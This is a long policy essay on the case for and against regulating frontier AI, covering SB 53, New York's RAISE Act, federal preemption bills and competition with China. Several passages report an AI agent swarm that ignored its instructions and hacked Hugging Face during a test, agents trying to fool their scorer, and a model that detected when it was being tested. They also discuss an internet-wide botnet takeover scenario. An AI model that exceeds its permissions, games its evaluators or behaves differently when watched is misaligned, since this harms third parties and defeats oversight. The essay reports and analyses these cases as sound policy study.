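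Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm that similarly disregarded its instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

For this to happen, capabilities would have to keep growing quickly and developers would have to fail to correct the behaviour in time. There is some evidence for both. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR, an independent evaluator, estimates Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers sometime in 2027. As for the behaviour, Anthropic and Meta have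 disclosed similar breaches. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) adds that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested, so the testers could not say whether it was safe.

Some security specialists see the July incident as an ordinary failure. Eric Capuano, who directs security operations at Black Hills Information Security, blames "an agent with too much access, too little scoping, and nobody watching the logs" in Global Security Mag's *Pacing AI innovation?*. He says companies already know the remedies, such as narrow permissions and human approval for risky actions, because human contractors cause the same problem. But he accepts that agents differ from contractors in speed and volume, and those differences matter a great deal if hundreds of agents work together. It also isn't reassuring that a leading AI company failed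 to apply well-known remedies during a test of hacking skills.

The incident is good evidence that agents can take serious actions nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence that they could take over the internet, which would require them to seize and hold huge numbers of machines while defenders, who also have AI, try to remove them. Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027, so his prediction hasn't failed or come true yet. He gave no probability and wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if none happened. A controlled test of whether agents can spread across well-defended computers and resist removal would be better evidence.

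### Who pays for the harm

If a model helps criminals shut down a hospital, the patients suffer most of the harm, although they had no say in the model's release. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the decision. Courts can make the developer pay for some of the damage afterwards, but a company can't pay more than it has.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a release that has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. Even if the courts worked perfectly, the owners could lose only their company, so their expected loss is $1 billion. If the release would earn them $2 billion, they have a financial reason to go ahead even though the expected damage exceeds their profit.

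Ted Miracco, who runs the security company Approov, told Global Security Mag that product liability is the most effective safeguard. He argues that AI companies would build safety in from the start if they had to pay for the misuse of their products, whereas government regulation will never keep pace with AI. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes passages in which he says that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not shield them from lawsuits.

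Miracco's argument works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for and a court can trace to its model. It works poorly for the largest harms, the ones Amodei's proposals address, partly because no payment can compensate people who have died.

An objection that is harder to answer is that the benefits of AI also go largely to outsiders. If the model in the example would give its users $10 billion of value beyond what they pay, releasing it would be good for society on balance, and a company that considered only its own profit might be too cautious. Premise 2 alone therefore doesn't show that developers take too much risk. The usual reply is that a short delay only postpones most benefits, whereas a catastrophe may be permanent. This is persuasive for a delay of a few weeks, but less so for one of several years, during which people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to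 cure.

### Competition between developers

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

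Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer everyone to slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, points out that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and its best researchers. It also reports that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without such safeguards.

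Companies do sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

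A delay can be costly for a company without doing much to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates that a six-week delay at Anthropic postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, which probably explains most of the gap. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

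The figure also leaves out the delay's stated purpose of improving security and alignment (making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend). Diario TI reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to this kind of work, with more than 100 others to follow. If their work makes the next model much safer, the six-week delay will have been worth more than 2 or 3 days.

Anthropic has also barred its researchers from using a newly trained frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days, except for safety work. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. The compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These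 estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, they suggest that voluntary restraint has a real but small effect, so premise 3 should be that competition limits how far companies slow down on their own.

Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good is a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices help a company recruit people and its rivals then copy the practices. If this works as well as he says, it's less clear why anyone needs a law. His answer, as Diario TI summarises it, is that one uncooperative company could endanger the public, so compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

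Outsiders also have difficulty checking what companies do. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Critics also question Amodei's motives, but the difficulty would remain even if he were sincere. The article still treats some delay as real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This supports the case for legal duties, since the threat of a penalty made the company's statement easier to believe.

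An American law would not bind Chinese companies, however. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but according to Freedom Bunker he also says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two in the US alone could use up the whole lead. He would therefore keep export controls on chips, and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to reach an international deal. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control AI much smarter than people.

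### What the state can do

Regulators already place supervisors inside some banks, which Amodei cites as a precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies. A law could require every frontier company to admit these evaluators, and could give an agency the power to stop a release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports on a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

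Libertarian critics doubt that officials can be trusted with this power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the big companies to write the rules and use them to shut out newcomers.

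Amodei asks for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, so the complaint isn't quite fair. But a good procedure doesn't give officials good judgement. They may also be biased towards blocking models, since the public will blame them for approving one that causes a disaster but will rarely notice the cures lost by blocking one. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and if he is right, wrongly blocking a model could lead to many deaths. He conceded in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that government action can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks, and that the doubters may be right.

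Lifland replies that a government power to block models has "many huge problems" but is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities. Lifland seems right about the companies' conflict of interest, but that doesn't show that officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Lifland also accepts that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment.

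Regulating frontier AI is difficult in practice. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which is a problem for any law that sets a limit on it. Amodei proposes no specific capability thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could design one that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions. He also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

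Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest how to act despite these doubts. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they recommend "low-regret" policies, such as training government testers, which prepare the government to slow AI down later but do little harm if the risks prove exaggerated. A long compulsory delay wouldn't qualify, because people would lose the benefits of better AI in the meantime even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. So premise 4 is easiest to defend for disclosure and testing, and hardest for a power to stop development.

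### Critics who put other harms first

Some critics agree that AI does harm and want the state to act, but think the argument focuses on the wrong harms. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, and three co-authors replied that it distracted from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. On this view, premise 1 draws attention to what models might do and away from what people do with them. A law like SB 53 does little about the harms they list.

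This is a strong argument against relying on a catastrophe law alone, but a weak one against having such a law. New York, for example, has passed laws on both kinds of harm. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the state has since 2025 required AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a bot, and that it enacted a law on chatbots and minors in October 2026. The critics can answer that legislators have limited time, and that Colorado weakened its law on discrimination by AI while other states were passing laws on catastrophe. It's hard to tell from these cases whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other.

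The two camps have also grown closer. On ModelTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that many people on the left used to distrust AI safety researchers because they saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. She thinks the Hugging Face incident and public anger about data centres brought the two camps together in the summer of 2026.

### How the premises became law

State legislators had turned part of the argument into law before Amodei wrote his essays. They relied on weaker premises than his and imposed weaker duties.

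In the findings of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, the California legislature states premise 1 only as a concern about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In place of premise 3, it says that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers report consistently and sufficiently. Uneven reporting is easier to prove than the claim that competition prevents restraint. The findings don't discuss who pays for a catastrophe. For premise 4, the legislature claims only that transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust. This is enough to support a disclosure law but not a power to block models.

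The governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from their internal use of their models. The summaries matter because a model can be dangerous before its release, as the July incident showed.

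New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also has a new office to oversee large developers, which must register with the state.

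Hochul's announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, says that experts and practitioners "readily acknowledge the potential for serious risks". It doesn't name any of these people, so readers can't tell which risks they had in mind or whether they thought this law would help.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to California's law, with independent safety audits added. California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis. Audits could reduce the gaming that worries Mowshowitz, provided the auditors are independent and know what to look for.

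It's doubtful whether SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, but the damage in July was far too small to qualify. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' attempts to fool the scorer meet that definition.

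Capuano wants companies to report such incidents in enough technical detail for others to build defences. SB 53 doesn't provide for this either, since it keeps the reports out of public records and has the state publish only anonymised summaries. There are good reasons to withhold details from attackers, but doing so also means defenders will learn less.

### A company with a large model and a small income

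Suppose a California company trained a model with 3×10^26 operations and earned $120 million last year. It has no affiliates. Its model is three times over the computing threshold, so the company is a "frontier developer". Its revenue is below $500 million, so it isn't a "large" one. The text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) gives it the following duties:

| Rule in SB 53 | This company | The same company with $600 million |
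|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
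| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety reports | No | Yes |
| Face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The company must report a critical incident to the state within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Its basic report must include details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The company does not have to state in this report whether it tested the model's ability to help with weapons.

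The last row of the table is the most surprising because the attorney general could not use the civil penalties clause against this company even if it hid an incident. The clause covers only large frontier developers. Other laws might still apply, and an employee who suffered retaliation could sue.

An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, which would have made this company a large developer. The company would also become one if it sold itself to a big technology company, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates. Even if it earned $2 billion this year, it would not count as a large developer until January, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

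The result would be much the same in New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the law requires basic transparency reports and incident reports from all the frontier developers it covers, but frameworks and registration only from large ones.

### What computation and revenue stand in for

Legislators care about what a model can do, but they use training computation as a substitute because a company can estimate it before training starts. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. Computation also does fairly well on two criteria that SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to consider when it reviews the law's definitions: whether developers can determine early on if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

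The weakness of a computation threshold is that the amount of computation needed for a given capability changes. If better methods halve that amount every year, then a model as good as the example company's would need 1.5×10^26 operations next year and 7.5×10^25 the year after. By then it would fall below the threshold but be just as dangerous. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes how New York's law covers distilled models.

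Officials also can't tell from the amount of training how many copies of a model are running or what those copies can access, so a threshold based on training can't detect dangers that come from either. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together, and Capuano would say that their access mattered more than their intelligence.

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford compliance, but much less about how dangerous its models are. New York's law as first signed covered developers based on what they spent on computation, which at least reflected how much they had put into their models. Hochul had it changed to match California's SB 53. In that law's findings, legislators explain that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledge that such companies may pose a catastrophic risk in the future.

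This is a reasonable concession to small companies, but it conflicts with premise 2. A company with $120 million in revenue probably has less money to pay its victims than Google does, so liability gives it less reason to be careful with an equally dangerous model. Yet the law requires less of it. The exemption makes most sense if small companies rarely train the most capable models. That may well be true now, but falling training costs could change it.

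The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power, so they will have to pass a new law each time the thresholds go out of date.

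## The arguments for deregulation: competition, cost and overstated risk

People who want fewer legal duties on AI developers give three main reasons: a rival will win if rules slow the country down, the rules cost more than they save, and the dangers are smaller than regulators think. Speakers often combine these reasons, but each needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others. For example, someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous might still oppose regulating it at home, for fear that a worse government would build it first.

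### The argument from competition

The first argument starts from a race claim:

1. The country that leads in frontier AI will gain a large advantage in military and economic power.
2. A rival, usually China, is close enough to take the lead.
3. Legal duties slow developers down enough to matter.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that the duties prevent.
5. So the government should remove the duties, or not impose them.

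People can accept that AI is dangerous and still make the competition argument. If the technology is as powerful as safety researchers say, it matters a great deal which government has it first. A country that falls behind may also have little say in any later agreement about safety. Evidence of great danger can therefore be used to support deregulation as well as regulation.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri traces the argument through American politics. Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House, in a fact sheet, called the safeguards in Biden's order onerous. In Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China by innovating faster and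 did not want to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, put the argument partly into practice. It told agencies that fund AI projects to consider a state's AI rules before sending money there. But it also told government testers to examine frontier models for national security risks, so the White House didn't think that winning required ignoring those risks.

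### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is all that matters. He says it makes sense only if three assumptions are all true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation really slows development, and being first brings a net strategic benefit despite the new dangers.

Abiri argues that AI spreads too fast for anyone to keep a durable lead, because computation gets cheaper, companies release models for anyone to download, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs. His figures on the gap between American and Chinese models end in February 2025, but in late 2026 Amodei estimated that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This supports Abiri's view that leads last for months rather than decades.

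It isn't clear that this helps his case, though. A short lead is easier to lose, so a rule that causes a six-month delay is more worrying if the lead is six months than if it is five years. Some people who cite China also want only to avoid being behind, rather than to gain a lasting lead, so their argument doesn't need the first assumption.

A short lead could also matter a lot if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and both move at the same speed until their models are good enough to double the pace of research. The leader reaches that point first, and in the six months before its rival does, it makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled. This scenario is not purely hypothetical, since METR estimates that Anthropic is already progressing at about twice its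 historical rate.

Abiri concedes that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. To the argument that early leads compound, he replies that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. This reply seems weak, since a chemical weapon doesn't help anyone design the next one. He could draw a better reply from his own discussion of leaks. A lead is worth little if a thief can copy the model's weights, so a government that wants to keep its lead has a reason to require good security from its developers. The argument from competition then supports removing some duties and imposing others.

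The second assumption is that rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, although the people who make it think the drag is high. He answers with examples of regulation that became faster or helped business. After Congress reformed drug approval in 1992 and again later, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Britain's financial regulator let start-ups test products under supervision in a "sandbox" and cut the usual authorisation time by 40%. IBM reported that adopting data-provenance standards reduced the time it took to clear outside data by 58%.

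These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than having no regulation. A wait of 10 months instead of 27 is still a delay for a drug company. The sandbox worked partly by easing ordinary procedures, which most supporters of deregulation would welcome, and IBM's standards came from industry. Abiri also accepts that badly designed rules burden companies. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

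Abiri is more persuasive about China, which has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. The technology company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE-Bot for roughly six months while regulators assessed its security, so Chinese developers don't have the complete freedom that some American politicians imagine. But the case also shows that a safety review can delay a developer by about six months, the low end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead. Abiri says that most leading Chinese models later passed review in weeks, once the paperwork was standardised.

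Some rules would slow AI developers more than others. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time but needn't delay a model. Lifland estimates that the compulsory wait Amodei wants would use up about two months, or a third of a six-month lead. Concern about China is therefore a much better argument against the wait than against the framework.

Abiri examines the third assumption over three periods. He expects the main dangers to be disinformation and hacking in the first year, biological weapons within one to three years, and AI that nobody can control after that. He argues that in each period deregulation removes the tools that governments need, such as labels that show where an image came from or screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If a country races to build a dangerous capability and the model then leaks, its enemies gain that capability too.

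This argument is convincing about dangers from a country's own developers, but less so about dangers from abroad. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an American company, and a bigger lead over China wouldn't have stopped them. But an American law can't stop a foreign intelligence service from writing propaganda with a Chinese model, although it could require American platforms to label the results.

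Abiri also chose an extreme position to refute. He defines the Regulation Sacrifice as the view that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. A more careful opponent could make the narrower argument that a particular rule slows development more than its safety benefits justify. Abiri's evidence doesn't refute that argument. His claim that a precautionary system has "few downsides" if the most powerful systems never arrive also assumes that the rules would impose little burden. Still, most of the politicians he quotes were talking about regulation in general, so he is answering what they said.

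The title of Abiri's article refers to a problem that both countries share. Beijing also presents AI as a contest between great powers, and in 2023 it dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, though it kept its content rules and security assessments. If each government cites the other's leniency to justify its own, both end up with weaker rules and neither gains on the other. The obvious solution is an agreement, but each side would have to check what the other is doing, and Abiri acknowledges that AI development inside commercial data centres is hard to monitor.

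### The argument from cost

The second argument would apply even if China did not exist:

1. Officials don't know enough about how people will use AI to write good rules in advance.
2. Compliance takes money and time, and fifty different sets of state rules multiply both.
3. The innovation lost is worth more than the harm prevented.
4. So legislators should remove the rules, or at least replace the states' rules with a single national set.

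The best defence of the first premise is Hayek's point, in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), that knowledge is scattered among many people. An official can't find out which forms waste the most time on every hospital ward, partly because the answer keeps changing. In AI, nobody knows which uses are valuable until people have tried them. A rule that stops people from trying a use also stops them from learning what benefits it would have brought, so those lost benefits are easy to overlook.

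In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted some regulation, such as bans on certain poisonous substances and limits on working hours, provided that the benefits outweighed the disadvantages. He objected mainly to officials directing production and worried much less about general rules that apply to everyone. A duty to report safety incidents is a general rule, and it also brings together knowledge that would otherwise stay scattered among companies. A power to stop one company's model is closer to the kind of control by officials that he feared.

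The second premise is that differing state laws form a harmful "patchwork". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that this patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Abiri notes that OpenAI and Google made similar complaints to the White House in 2025, and that Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

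A patchwork of state AI laws is most expensive when the laws differ, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a start-up spends $200,000 to comply with one state's law. If nine other states copy that law word for word, each might add $10,000 in filings, for a total of $290,000. If all ten states write their own definitions and tests, the total could reach $2 million. A start-up with $5 million in revenue might not survive that, while Google could easily afford it.

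So the complaint is strongest against laws that differ from each other and apply to small companies, as laws on hiring software might. It is much weaker against the frontier AI laws of California and New York, which are very similar and exempt smaller companies from the strictest requirements.

Hayek's point about knowledge also counts against a single national rule. Congress can't gather scattered knowledge any better than a state legislature can, and its mistakes affect the whole country. If states try different rules, people can compare the results. Supporters of preemption can answer that state laws affect people in other states. A developer that sells one model everywhere will probably build it to the strictest state's standard, so Texans would live with a rule that Californians chose. This is a good objection to state rules on how companies build models, but not to rules on how people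 use them, because an employer in Colorado can follow Colorado's hiring rules without affecting anyone in Texas.

### The campaign against state laws

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Supporters combined the competition and cost arguments, warning that the country would lose the race to China without it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1, and that an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. The moratorium was the most deregulatory form of preemption because it would have removed state duties without adding federal ones.

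Trump's order of December 2025 sought some of the same results without Congress. Besides the litigation task force and the threat to broadband money, it told agencies to consider withholding other grants from states whose AI laws conflicted with the pursuit of "AI dominance" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone. Members of both parties opposed the order, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said an executive order "can't block states".

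The White House also lobbied state legislators directly. In early 2026 the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, an AI transparency bill for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan, publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors might use, and report safety incidents within 15 days. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

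Neither half of the patchwork argument fits HB 286 well. Its main duties covered only rich companies, and its threshold and reporting deadline matched California's, so most of the extra work for a developer would have been the child protection plan. One could still object that each new law lets another state attorney general interpret the same words differently. But if that makes a bill "unfixable", then no state frontier law would be acceptable, whatever it cost to follow. Fiefia, a former Google sales manager, later beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, which suggests that opposing the White House on this did him little harm with Utah Republicans.

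In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. It would have kept states from regulating AI development while leaving them their general powers over matters such as fraud and child protection. It also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. Under this plan, a state could have lost its frontier AI law without a federal law replacing it.

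Delay has drawbacks for both sides. At the May 2026 discussion covered by Broadband Breakfast, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another think tank, said that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws that differ from one another. Opponents can reply that those laws also give Congress a reason to act.

### The argument that the risks are overstated

The third argument is about the danger itself:

1. People will adopt AI gradually and will keep control of it.
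2. They can therefore notice most problems and fix them as they appear.
3. Rules against predicted disasters will often target the wrong ones, and will use up money and freedom that people need to deal with the right ones.
4. So governments should help society to adapt instead of restricting the technology.

The argument that the risks are overstated is different from the argument that it is too early to regulate, which is a claim about how much anyone knows. Someone who argues that the risks are overstated may be quite confident that they are manageable.

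The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed premises 2 and 3 in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which is predicting and preventing a danger, from resilience, which is the ability to cope with and recover from dangers nobody expected. He argued that societies become safer largely by trial and error, so a society that forbids every trial that might go wrong loses the safety improvements those trials would have produced. It also becomes poorer, which is dangerous in itself. A country with good hospitals and plenty of engineers can deal with many disasters it never planned for.

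Wildavsky still thought anticipation made sense when people can predict a danger well and know a remedy that works. A test for whether a model gives useful help with a known biological weapon might qualify. His general approach of learning from errors also depends on society surviving them. Engineers can learn from many small software failures, but an engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before anyone learned much.

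Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, applied similar ideas to AI in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they meant that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. A new model can appear in months, but companies then have to build products with it, and workers and institutions have to change how they operate. This is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. The delay gives people time to respond. They also think that a model often can't detect a harmful request, because the harm depends on context. An email asking for a payment might be honest or a fraud. They would therefore put many of the defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters. They worry that restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

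Their essay supports deregulation less than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend incident reporting, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, since people can't adapt to problems they never hear about. They reject the idea that regulation must slow adoption, citing a US law passed in 2000 that helped electronic signatures spread by making them legally valid. Abiri cites their position as an alternative to the arms race view. Their recommendations are fairly consistent with SB 53, but not with a power to block models.

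OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital or bank had decided to adopt them. This somewhat weakens the first premise, because slow adoption gives no protection against a system that causes harm without being adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the remedies Capuano recommended are ordinary security measures of the kind they favour. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on developers taking those measures.

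Supporters of deregulation sometimes use only half of this argument. In Paris, Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But repealing a law doesn't by itself make a hospital's computers more resilient. Somebody has to pay for the repairs, and in some cases a law may have to require them.

### When preemption adds duties

All three arguments can lead to a demand for preemption, but some preemption bills would give developers more duties than they have now:

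| Proposal | State laws it would override | Main federal duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft (March 2026) | Only laws that conflict with it | Audits for political bias in high-risk systems, child-safety duties |
| Great American AI Act, House draft (June 2026) | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits every six months, incident reports |
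| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July 2026) | Duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Safety frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports, emergency orders |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | State AI laws, to an unsettled extent | Duty of care, power to block a release |

Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes Blackburn's draft. The two House proposals come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

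Their June draft would have let states keep their laws on the use of AI but barred them from regulating its development. In exchange, companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to give licensed auditors full access to their records, staff and systems, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have received $300 million over three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports.

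Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists opposition to the draft bill from industry, civil society and labour groups. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". He objected mainly that states could not respond to new dangers, even if the federal duties were initially as strict as California's.

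Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills and introduced its safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called them the strongest federal rules yet for the industry. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) supports that description.

The FRONTIER Act differs from SB 53 in which developers it covers. A hypothetical California company with $120 million in revenue escapes most of SB 53. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is "large" if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If the company has spent that much, it would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year, neither of which California requires of it. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue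 and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would also face assessments by licensed outside organisations, which would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The bill also drops that condition, so developers would probably have to report something like the Hugging Face attack.

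Its emergency orders would go furthest, letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, development or even use inside the company if the Secretary found that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. The company could demand a hearing and challenge a final order in court. PolicyRisk puts the maximum penalties for disobeying an order at $10 million and ten years in prison.

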